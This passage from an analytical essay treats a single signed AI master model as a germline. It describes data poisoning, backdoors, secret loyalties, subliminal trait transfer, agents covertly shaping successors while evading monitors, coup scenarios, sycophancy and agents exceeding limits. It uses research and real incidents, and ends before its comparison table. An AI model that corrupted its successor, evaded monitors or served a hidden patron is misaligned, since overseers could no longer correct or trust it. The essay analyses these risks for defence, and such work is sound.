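Capture resembles a selfish mutation in one important way, which is that the captor succeeds by controlling how copies are made, whether or not the master is any better at its work. But a selfish mutation has to outmultiply its rivals, and instances in a germline design leave no descendants, so anything comparable can happen only when the authority chooses a successor to the master. Suppose that one candidate in ten has a trait that triples its chance of selection without making it any better or safer. The probability that the next master has the trait is then 3 in 12, or 25 per cent. If it does, every new instance has the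 trait too, whereas a driving gene would need many generations to spread so far.

Animals also have some internal defence against drive. A gene that spreads at the expense of the whole animal harms nearly all the animal's other genes, so selection favours mutations elsewhere in the genome that suppress it. Some biologists have compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority has an interest in restraining each member. A single set of weights lacks this defence because its parts do not reproduce separately.

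### What a single master lacks

Every animal that breeds has its own germline, and each child receives a different set of new mutations. The Danish donor's mutation was a disaster for some families but made no measurable difference to the overall health of Europe's population. Chief's mutation did more damage because his descendants made up so much of the breed. With a single master version, every instance comes from it, so either all of them inherit a fault or none do.

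Animals also have two copies of most genes. One sound copy of *APAF1* kept Chief and millions of his descendants healthy, but it also hid the fault in the other copy. Instances have no second copy of the weights to compensate for a flaw in the master, so the flaw takes full effect whenever the right conditions arise. An accidental flaw may therefore show sooner than Chief's did.

Recombination, the exchange of segments between a parent's two sets of chromosomes, lets breeders separate good genes from bad. They can keep most of what made Chief valuable and use a DNA test to select calves without the mutation. Nobody can reliably separate good from bad in a model's weights, because one behaviour may depend on numbers scattered throughout the file, and changing them may alter other behaviours. Without recombination, harmful mutations also tend to build up in a population, because once the last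 individual free of them dies, the survivors cannot combine their healthy segments to produce offspring without them. This buildup is called Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller. Operators can reverse it by restoring an old master, provided they kept one that predates the fault.

The most serious difference is that germline designs lack natural selection. A harmful mutation in animals usually makes its carriers leave fewer offspring, which keeps it rare without anyone having to discover it. A mutation that halves the number of offspring of anyone who inherits one copy settles at a frequency of only about twice the rate at which it newly arises. A germline design is meant to prevent evolution by removing the link between how an instance fares and what later instances are like, but this also removes the automatic check on harmful changes. An instance that fails disastrously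 has no effect on the next one made unless somebody notices the failure, traces it to the master and stops the copying.

### What a single master makes easier

A human child has about 71 new mutations, while a copy of the weights file that passes its signature check has no changes. The gradual deterioration that germ cells must constantly repair is therefore hardly a problem for the weights.

Operators can also examine a master far more thoroughly than a clinic can examine a donor. Jackson Kirkman-Brown, a professor at the University of Birmingham quoted by Farrant, notes that sperm are difficult to screen because each one in a sample is slightly different. Instances of one master start out identical, so a fault that testers find in one is present in all, and testers can run the same model through a million trials. They can also read every number in the file, though they may not understand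 what the numbers do.

The greatest advantage of AI populations is that faulty instances can be recalled. Nobody can remove a mutation from a child, and the best that doctors can offer the donor's children is lifelong monitoring. Operators can replace faulty instances with sound ones, if they know where all of them are. The sperm bank had only the clinics' addresses, and the clinics lost track of some families. An AI developer whose customers run instances on their own machines could be in the same position, unless it records each new instance in a central register when it issues the permit to mint.

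Reports of strange behaviour would also need to reach one place. The donor's affected children were spread over many countries, and their doctors did not connect the cases until some of them met in 2024. If thousands of organisations each see one odd failure and put it down to chance, nobody will suspect the master. The bank's response in 2020 also suggests that when an instance has shown a serious fault and a test of the master finds nothing, the operators should not resume minting until they have asked how likely the test was to detect that fault.

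Biological mutation rates can't be used to predict how often a master will be corrupted. The figure of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ describes chemical damage and copying mistakes, and digital checks nearly eliminate the equivalent errors in a master. The remaining faults come from training, mistaken approvals and deliberate attacks, and no one has measured how often these occur over many generations of masters. Mutations also arise regardless of their effects, and most have no noticeable effect, whereas an attacker chooses a change to serve a purpose and can study the planned tests before making it.

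## How can the master be corrupted, and can present instances corrupt the next one?

A master version can be corrupted during training, either by accident or because someone has poisoned the data. It can also be corrupted during approval, if someone substitutes other weights, takes control of the minting decision or steals the signing key. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could try any of these attacks from inside the organisation. This inside route is the most awkward for a germline design because instances of the present master already do much of the work of building the next one. If they can pass a trait to it through that work, changes in the soma reach the germline despite the design.

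### Accidents in training

Developers first train a model on a vast collection of text (pre-training), then use smaller sets of examples and rewards for good answers (post-training). They don't write its behaviour line by line, so either stage can introduce a fault that nobody intended.

A badly chosen set of training examples could change the master's character well beyond the subject of those examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained finished models a little further on computer code with security holes that the user in the examples had not asked for. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples requested it for a security class, so the damage seems to come from what the examples imply about the kind of assistant that would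 write them.

Writing about AI may be another unintended source of corruption. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that discussion of misaligned AI in the training text can make models misaligned. In its tests, a model chooses between an aligned and a misaligned action in situations taken from well-known texts on AI risk. In one situation, the misaligned action is to give a successor the model's own values while making the successor appear to evaluators to follow the official specification. If the argument is right, stories about AI systems that corrupt their successors could make such corruption a little more likely.

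Developers also make ordinary mistakes. While developing its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks in a model of that capability, but it judged that more capable models would require more rigour. Training errors are more dangerous when evaluation has errors too, because evaluation is supposed to catch them.

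### Poisoned data

An outsider can corrupt a master without breaking into anything, because developers collect much of their pre-training text from the public internet. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code collections. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those collections, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne stress that the researcher acted alone.

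Souly and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that as few as 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models trained on more text but did not need more poisoned documents. The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the attack depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training text.

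If 250 documents in a collection of a billion were poisoned, someone who read 10,000 at random would have a 1 in 400 chance of seeing even one of them. The largest model in the study was much smaller than today's leading ones, so it is an extrapolation to say that 250 would still be enough for a frontier master. But a separate study of 24 models, which Banerjee and Aarne also cite, found that larger models learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did.

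An outsider who poisons pre-training data has little control over the result. The developer's filters may remove the poisoned text, or the model may learn something other than what the attacker wanted. Poisoning post-training data gives more control, but most of that data is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access. User feedback is one exception, because if a developer trains on ratings from the public, attackers could draw out bad answers and rate them highly. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check post-training data less strictly than pre-training data, because they are well aware of poison on the public internet and may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

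Reading the training data more carefully would not always help. In later work, Betley and colleagues showed that a model can learn both a trigger and the harmful behaviour by generalising from other examples, even when neither appears in the data.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger and the behaviour in advance, as in the hypothetical case of the coding model that weakened American software. With a secret loyalty, the attacker sets only the goal of serving someone, and the model works out when and how to act. This demands much more of the model, which has to represent who that person is and what they want, recognise an opportunity, and judge whether acting would be too risky.

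A backdoor does its harm while the corrupted master is in use, and it may disappear when the developers train a successor on other data. A secret loyalty can last longer because the master's goal can include passing the loyalty on to its successors. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that an attacker with large ambitions almost always needs the loyalty to be passed on, since the model they corrupt today probably won't be the one running when AI holds real power.

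The need to pass a loyalty on to the next model also makes it easier to catch. A loyal model can favour its patron in many small ways, but it can influence its successor only through a few channels, such as the training data, the decisions about how to train, or the weights. Defenders can concentrate on those channels, provided that their monitoring systems are not already loyal to the same person.

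A loyalty that holds up in unfamiliar situations probably also takes more poisoned data than a simple backdoor, though nobody knows how much more. Researchers have so far produced only modest examples. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that proof-of-concept loyalties can already be trained into openly available models, and that auditors who can only question the model from outside fail to detect them. The paper also mentions a frontier model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This falls far short of plotting on someone's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence, agency and situational awareness for that, but may acquire them in the near future.

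### Swapped weights, captured decisions and stolen keys

An attacker who can reach the weights file could edit the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne consider this fairly easy to detect, because setting weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise makes the model suddenly worse than the copies that developers routinely save during training. They worry more about a model swap, in which the attacker trains a corrupt model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it.

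A signature stops a swap only if the swap comes after the signing. To guard against an earlier swap, the developers must sign each saved stage of training and check where each came from, so that a file with no history stands out. Someone who has stolen the signing key can make a swap at any time.

An attacker who captures the minting decision can have a corrupt master approved through the authority's usual procedure, without forging a file or stealing a key. Every record of the approval is genuine. This would be hard for an outsider, but might not be for someone who is already a member of the authority.

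Banerjee and Aarne compare four kinds of attacker: states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI. They rate states as the most likely, because states have money, skilled teams and a record of sabotaging other countries' technology, although getting caught would harm their diplomatic relations. They think terrorists would mostly have to rely on crude poisoning of public data. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can earn more with less effort from ransom or theft.

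Insiders may have less money than a state, but they know the systems and have a legitimate reason to use them. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence the people who would review it. Engineers who handle the training data and weights every day also have many opportunities, and attract less attention. In a germline design, a chief executive who already controls the minting authority could change its purpose, and defences against intruders would not prevent this.

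### Traits that pass from one model to another

Developers often use one model to help train another. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, finds that AI agents at the leading companies now generate and filter pre-training text and provide the reward scores for new models during post-training. An agent here is an AI instance that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.

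A model can pass on traits through text in which no reader would find them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to like owls too. A misaligned teacher also passed on its misalignment through written reasoning, even after the researchers had filtered out anything obviously misaligned. The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing the same base model, the version that comes out of pre-training. This does little to protect a germline design, because the present master and its successor may well share a base.

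A 2026 follow-up, *Phantom Transfer* by Draganov and colleagues, found a related effect between models that do not share a base. The researchers instructed a Gemma 3 model to love the United Kingdom and collected its short answers to general questions. They removed every answer that openly referred to the UK and trained other models on the rest, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Those models still became more favourable to the UK. Paraphrasing every answer did not prevent this, nor did filtering the answers with a model that had been given an exact description of the attack. The researchers could not identify what in the text carried the trait.

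Both experiments transmitted fairly simple tendencies, such as naming the UK as a favourite country. Nobody has shown that innocent-looking text can transmit something as complex as working out how to advance British interests without getting caught. But if filtering cannot remove even a fondness for owls, the operators of a germline design can't assume that clean-looking training text will keep the present master's traits out of its successor.

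### When instances build the next master

Weismann held that nothing passes from the body to the germ cells. Copying the master follows this rule, because an instance adds nothing to the master it came from. Building a successor can break the rule if instances write the training code, choose the training text, score the successor's answers or help test it, since each of these jobs can let something from the instance into the next master. The signature check can't detect this, because a successor is supposed to differ from the previous version.

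In *RSI Control*, Zhou and Sehwag (2026) tested whether AI agents can deliberately pass on a trait in this way. They gave six leading models ordinary jobs in training a small successor, such as filtering its training text or teaching it to refuse harmful requests. In some runs, they also asked the agent to give the successor an extra property without drawing attention to it. Most of these properties were harmless stand-ins, such as a preference for Sichuan food in place of a political slant, so that the agents' reluctance to do harm would not affect the measurement of what they were able to do.

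A run counted as a success only if the successor showed the property in tests that the agent had not seen, showed it more than successors from ordinary runs did, and still did its main job well. Of 374 runs, 135 succeeded, or 36 per cent. In another 45, the successor showed the property but did its main job less well. The two best agents, Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, succeeded in about half of their runs, and the weakest agent succeeded in one in seven.

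Success depended mainly on control of the training data. When the agent could write or select the examples, the best combinations of job and property succeeded 73 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 3 of 34 runs when it could set only the rewards. Rewards can strengthen only what a model already does, so they can't train a successor to refuse to discuss chess if it never refuses in the first place.

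Goals were harder to pass on than abilities or dispositions. The agents succeeded in 45 per cent of the runs that changed an ability, 38 per cent of those that instilled a disposition, and 20 per cent of those that gave the successor a goal to pursue in new situations. A secret loyalty would fall into this last group. On most of these tasks, the successor pursued the goal in situations like those in its training but not in unfamiliar ones. Still, Zhou and Sehwag report that agents were able to instil one goal that was a rule about how the *next* model's training data should look. A fault needs a goal like this to pass from one generation to another without outside help.

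Zhou and Sehwag also had other AI models read the record of each run and score how suspicious it looked. Even when the agents had only a general instruction to stay covert, some successful runs looked no more suspicious than innocent ones. In one run by Claude Opus 5, every step had a plausible engineering reason and all three monitors let it pass. When the agents had a list of evasion tactics, detection in one case fell to 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Monitors that could also read the agents' reasoning caught most attacks. The agents could weaken this defence for the next generation by training a successor to leave part of its reasoning out of what the monitor sees.

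The agents in this experiment did what the researchers asked, so the results show that agents are able to do this but not whether an AI would do it unasked. The successors were also very small, and one agent controlled a whole stage of training. A large company has many people and agents working on the same model, which should make it harder for one of them to insert something unnoticed.

Instances can influence later ones without changing the master. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Das, Tay and colleagues gave an AI agent a harmful goal that it could not yet carry out, then checked whether a later, well-behaved agent would carry it out after reading the first agent's notes. The later agent did so in 58 per cent of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal, and in 18 per cent when they only described what that agent cared about. Weaker models could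 also influence more capable ones this way. A fault in one master could therefore reach instances of its successor through old notes, even if the operators had trained the successor perfectly.

### How long could a fault last?

The earlier estimate of how faults accumulate assumed that each new master had the same small chance of being faulty, *q*, whatever the previous one was like. Suppose instead that a faulty master has a chance *t* of passing its fault to its successor without anyone catching it. A sound master still has a chance *q* of producing a faulty successor. In the long run, the share of masters that are faulty is

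*q* / (1 − *t* + *q*)

and once a fault has appeared, it lasts on average for 1/(1 − *t*) masters in a row. The table uses the same illustrative value of *q* as before, 0.001.

| Chance that a fault passes to the successor | Average number of faulty masters in a row | Share of masters that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 36% | 1.6 | 0.16% |
| 90% | 10 | 1% |
| 99% | 100 | 9% |
| 100% | no end | eventually all |

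Zhou and Sehwag's 36 per cent success rate is not an estimate of *t*, because their agents acted on request and the figure does not account for monitoring. But it does show that moderate success in passing on a fault would hardly matter, since a lasting chain of corrupt masters requires transmission that almost never fails.

Some faults are more likely than others to pass to the successor, and those faults last longer. If two faults arise equally often, and one has a 36 per cent chance of passing to the successor while the other has a 99 per cent chance, the second will account for more than 98 per cent of all faulty masters. This is a kind of natural selection, but it acts on one lineage over time instead of on many competing copies, so a rule against self-copying does not stop it. The operators can stop it only by keeping the present instances' influence on the successor low, or by catching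 most faults at each handover.

### Chains of corrupt generations

Two well-known accounts describe how a chain of this kind might start, one by design and the other by accident.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a scenario in which the head of an AI company replaces employees with AI systems that openly obey only the head, then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation does the same to the one after it, until secretly loyal systems control military equipment and seize power. No other person has to know about the order. If an army tests the systems only before buying them, it may be too late, because the loyal systems that helped develop the product can also work on getting it past the tests.

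This scenario would require AI that is better than the best human experts at the relevant work, few people left inside the company who might notice, and outside auditors with weaker AI or too little access. Forethought, a research organisation, thought in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing, partly because the work would need so many technical staff. It expected automation to remove that obstacle. Even then, the loyalty would have to survive every handover. If it had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each one, it would have only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten.

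The other account is the "misalignment cycle" described by Pistillo and colleagues, which nobody plans. A company unknowingly gives part of its research to a misaligned agent. The agent influences training so that its successor is misaligned too, and sabotages the tests that would have revealed the misalignment. Each generation is more capable than the last, so the possible harm grows.

Pistillo and colleagues label their diagram of the cycle as illustrative, and they cite no case in which an agent corrupted its successor without being told to. They do cite real cases of agents breaking other limits. Agents have tried to hack government websites and outside companies, and agents at OpenAI have started deployments with monitoring disabled. These cases give reason to doubt that agents will stay within their instructions while working on a successor, but they do not show that any agent has tried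 to give a successor its own goals.

AI's growing role in research is better documented. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code the company adds to its software. Claude also "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent six months earlier. Leading means it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the work. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company adds that Claude does not work fully autonomously on any part of the research it measured.

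### How much of this work do people check?

Pistillo and colleagues report that people review less than 0.01 per cent of what AI agents do inside the companies. The figure given for Anthropic elsewhere in the report is about a hundred times lower.

The figures in a footnote let one recompute the share of transcripts that people read at Anthropic. A transcript is the record of one agent's work. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, so the weekly total must be between 50 million and 100 million. People read about 50 a week, which is between 0.00005 and 0.0001 per cent of the total.

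| Figure | Share that people review | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Overall claim | less than 0.01% | fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| OpenAI | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Anthropic, main text | 0.0001% or less | 1 in 1 million at most |
| Anthropic, recomputed | 0.00005% to 0.0001% | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 1 million |

The overall claim is therefore correct but very loose for Anthropic. The two companies' figures also aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's figure covers coding work that its monitors passed on for review, while Anthropic's covers only its most-used internal platform.

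The monitors need to bring the right transcripts to people's attention, because reading transcripts at random would achieve almost nothing. If an attempt to corrupt the next master left traces in 1,000 transcripts in one week, a person who read 50 out of 50 million at random would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any of them. It is therefore not necessarily a bad sign that people read only a small share of the transcripts. However, they read only about 1 in 2,000 of even the flagged transcripts, after other AI systems have filtered and summarised them.

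The human check therefore depends heavily on AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, as instances of one master would. Apollo Research has tested monitors at both companies by planting flaws for them to find, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

The monitors catch some things quickly. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run still took two and a half hours. A large incident could overwhelm the reviewers. Reading 5,000 serious flags at 50 transcripts a week would take almost two years, although a company would presumably bring in more people in an emergency.

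People check more than the millionth of the work that Apollo's figures might suggest, because they review code as well as transcripts. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which suggests that people still examine a good deal of what the agents produce. Someone who reads the code might notice a strange rule for selecting training text without opening the transcript of the agent that wrote the rule. But a trait carried by innocent-looking text, as in the owl experiment, would probably escape both kinds of review.

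### People still approve the successor

The strongest evidence against a closed loop is that people still decide which models to release. According to the detailed section of Apollo's report, decision-making is the least advanced part of the handover to AI agents. People still set the broad direction of research, and chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees give the final approval. The report's summary, however, describes safety assessments and deployment decisions as increasingly handled by AI agents.

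Other evidence supports this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says of AI that could develop its own successor without help, "We are not there yet". METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, AI was speeding up the work mainly by helping human researchers, and could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

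As long as a person can refuse to sign, the present master does not choose its own successor. How much this protects depends on where that person gets their information. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly favouring. They do not report how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the agent's influence is unclear. Even so, a minting authority made up entirely of people could approve a corrupt successor in good faith if instances of the present master ran the tests and wrote the report the authority relied on.

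## What happened when real signing authorities and master copies failed?

Software companies, vaccine makers and AI developers already make huge numbers of copies from single protected sources, and some of those sources have failed. None of these organisations ran a full germline design, but nine of the failures are close enough to test two expectations. The first is that a valid signature gives no protection once the source is bad, and the second is that outsiders find the fault more often than the responsible authority does. Both hold up fairly well, though the second is less certain than it looks from these cases.

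### Two captured signing keys

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs the certificates web browsers use to recognise genuine websites. In 2011 an intruder took control of its signing servers. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of the official investigation, found that the intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. The intruder didn't need to steal the signing keys, because the captured servers could use any key that was active in the hardware where DigiNotar kept it.

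DigiNotar was the first to notice the false certificates. On 19 July, staff repaired an automatic check that had stopped working, and it found certificates with no match in the company's records. Staff revoked the false certificates they could find, and by the end of the month they believed the matter was closed. But they had missed a certificate for Google's sites. In August, someone used it to intercept traffic meant for Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. On 28 August, a Gmail user with an Iranian internet provider asked on a Google forum about a warning from the Chrome browser. Chrome had rejected the certificate, despite its valid signature, because the browser ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites.

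DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them, so nobody could tell from the logs which certificates were genuine. Investigators therefore changed the service that browsers use to check certificates so that it rejected every certificate missing from the company's records, not only those known to be false. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, most browser makers did the same, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, criticised DigiNotar in *Operation Black Tulip* for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities. The company formally reported the break-in to the police on 5 September, almost seven weeks after its own check had revealed it.

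Microsoft lost control of a signing key it had created in 2016. When someone logs in to an email account, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass with a signature that the mail system checks. In 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government, was using the key to make its own tokens. According to the official US inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the key should have worked only for consumer accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's checks meant that it also worked for companies and governments, which gave the group access to essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online.

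The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The known access began in mid-May 2023, but it may have started earlier, since Microsoft normally kept logs for only 30 days.

The State Department noticed the activity on 15 June through an alarm rule that its security staff had written. This rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day.

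Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. Almost immediately the group began trying other ways to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests that the remedy worked. Finding and warning the victims took weeks, with mixed success, because only Microsoft could identify most of them. Nine months later the company was still investigating 46 hypotheses and did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. It had published a probable explanation in September 2023 and soon realised it was inaccurate, but corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board.

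The key was also two years past its planned retirement. Microsoft changed its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a major outage linked to the procedure. It had no alert for old keys that were still active. The operators of a germline design would also be tempted to put off replacing a signing key, because replacing it can interrupt every instance that depends on it, while leaving it in place causes no visible trouble.

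### Two captured software releases

An attacker who can change a product before the authority signs it does not need the signing key. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor and manage their computer networks. Intruders whom the US government later identified as the Russian foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in Orion's updates. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), from the US Government Accountability Office, dates the first break-in to as early as January 2019. The intruders began adding the malicious code in February 2020, and customers could download it from late March to early June. SolarWinds had signed the malicious file with its own legitimate certificate, according to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.

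SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* explains that the intruders made their change inside the automated system that turns source code into a finished program, and left the stored source code alone. Inspecting only the source code would have missed the change, much as a blood test would have missed the Danish sperm donor's mutation. The company now builds its software in three separate environments and compares the results, so an attacker would have to make the same change in all three to go unnoticed.

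After a customer installed the update, the malicious file did nothing for about two weeks. The attack stayed hidden for about nine months after the attackers first inserted the code. A security firm found evidence of it in November 2020. The Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response* names the firm as FireEye, which told SolarWinds on 12 December. FireEye was one of the victims and found the backdoor while investigating a break-in at its own offices.

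Nearly 18,000 customers could have received a bad update, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. An official at the US National Security Council counted nine federal agencies among the victims. Some customers never installed the update, and others kept the program off the internet. The attackers seem to have ignored most of the rest. This restraint fits the earlier argument that a captor who wants to stay hidden has to pass up most opportunities. The number of known victims is therefore a poor measure of how many systems a captor could have reached.

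The US government ordered its agencies to disconnect or switch off affected copies of Orion, and SolarWinds issued clean versions. SolarWinds had also used its certificate to sign products with no known fault, so when it revoked the certificate on 8 March 2021, it had to rebuild, re-sign and re-release those products. Removing the bad update did not necessarily remove the intruders. GAO warned that they might have set up other ways into the victims' networks that nobody had found. The quality of records also varied widely between agencies, which hampered their investigations.

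In the case of XZ Utils, the attacker became part of the signing authority. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in nearly every Linux system. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements, and over the next two years gained the right to publish new versions. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions, signed in the ordinary way, containing a backdoor that could have given its owner remote control of affected machines.

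Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who had no part in the project, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the first bad release. By then the backdoor had reached mostly experimental and test editions of Linux, but not the stable editions that most servers run. Distributors went back to older versions within days, and Collin took over the project again. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

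Freund found the backdoor largely by luck. If it had been a little faster, he would have had no reason to look, and the bad version would probably have gone into the stable editions over the following months. The attacker spent more than two years earning trust before misusing it, so a review of Jia Tan's record at any time before February 2024 would have found mostly good work.

### Errors in an update and a vaccine

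CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs deep inside the Windows operating system, and it frequently sends the program new data on which threats to look for. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates made computers crash, and many crashed again every time they restarted. The company's own analysis found that the update relied on 21 pieces of information, while the program supplied only 20. This fault had been in the product since February, but earlier updates had done no harm because they accepted any value for the twenty-first item. An automatic checker, which had a fault of its own, passed the July update.

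CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By Microsoft's estimate, it had hit 8.5 million Windows machines, or about 109,000 for each minute it was available. The number of machines a faulty update reaches depends on how fast it is sent out as well as how long it stays available, and CrowdStrike sent this kind of update to all its customers at once, including those who had chosen to run an older version of the program as a precaution. Withdrawing the update did not fix machines that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike reported that 97 per cent were back online. The company now releases such updates in stages.

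The other error involved a literal master copy. Makers of live vaccines keep a master stock of the weakened virus and another of the cells in which they grow it. They make every batch within a few steps of these stocks, so the virus has little chance to mutate. This is probably the closest thing in everyday use to a germline design, and its purpose is similar.

In early 2010, an academic team in San Francisco reported that it had read all the genetic material it could find in eight live vaccines, instead of testing for a list of known contaminants. The team found DNA from porcine circovirus 1, a pig virus, in Rotarix, which protects infants against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea. The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, then found the same DNA in its master cells and virus seed, and concluded that it had been there since early development. Doctors had been giving the vaccine since 2004. About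 a million children in the United States had received it, and the company had distributed tens of millions of doses worldwide. Every batch had passed its release tests because none of those tests was for this virus.

The pig virus is not known to cause illness in people. On 22 March the US Food and Drug Administration advised doctors to pause their use of Rotarix and suggested a competing vaccine, RotaTeq. Tests in the following weeks found DNA from pig circoviruses in RotaTeq as well. The two companies had developed their vaccines separately, but both had used an enzyme from pigs, which was the most likely source of the contamination. This common-cause failure weakens the case for protecting a population with several independent masters, unless their makers also check which ingredients the masters share. For an AI system, the shared ingredient could be training text.

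In May the agency allowed doctors to use Rotarix again without first requiring GlaxoSmithKline to replace the master, because it judged that the known benefits far outweighed a theoretical risk. The company promised to develop a version without the pig virus, and trials of it appeared about a decade later. The proven fault in the master did not lead to a recall, because going without the vaccine would have harmed more children than the contamination was likely to. A society that relied heavily on one lineage of AI might reason the same way about a fault that seemed mild.

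### Failures in AI services

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, was a faulty successor that the company approved in good faith. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the developers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

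OpenAI tested the update before release. Its automatic tests generally looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update. It has since called this the wrong decision and said it will block releases over such concerns in future.

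The trial missed the flattery, which probably helped the update win approval because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. The flattery appears to be a real example of a trait that raises a candidate's chance of selection without improving the candidate. Releasing a successor gradually, as Google recommends for its software, would not have helped much if the operators had still measured only how well users liked it.

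OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, users' complaints and the company's own monitoring had convinced it that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery before the rollback. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That is an upper limit on the update's reach, and nobody has published how many of them used the updated model in those few days. The recovery was quick because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had a good earlier version.

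In the next failure, on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok's account on the social network X. A system prompt is the written instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation. The change altered Grok's central instructions but not its weights.

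Users noticed within hours, and xAI soon restored the instructions. It also began publishing its system prompts so that outsiders could check them. Although this capture was small and clumsy, it exposes a gap in any germline design that protects only the weights. A corrupt master affects the instances that operators mint from it later, while a change to the central instructions can affect every running instance at once, including those minted from a sound master. The instructions therefore need their own signature and permit.

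xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within a day or two, users found that when they asked for its opinion on a contested subject, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched for Musk's views before it answered. They could see this because Grok displayed its searches. xAI's explanation was that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, and therefore looked for what the company or Musk had said. On that account nobody planted the behaviour, and it was an error. Outsiders have no way to confirm this.

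Grok 4 fits the description of the unnamed model in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, although its loyalty was hardly secret, since users could see it at work. xAI changed the system prompt, which stopped the searches that users had complained about. This did not change the weights, so the underlying tendency may have remained, and a successor trained on Grok 4's answers could in principle pick it up.

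### Comparing the nine cases

The times in the table run from the first bad copy or the first known misuse to the first discovery. For CrowdStrike and Rotarix, they also show how long the fault was present.

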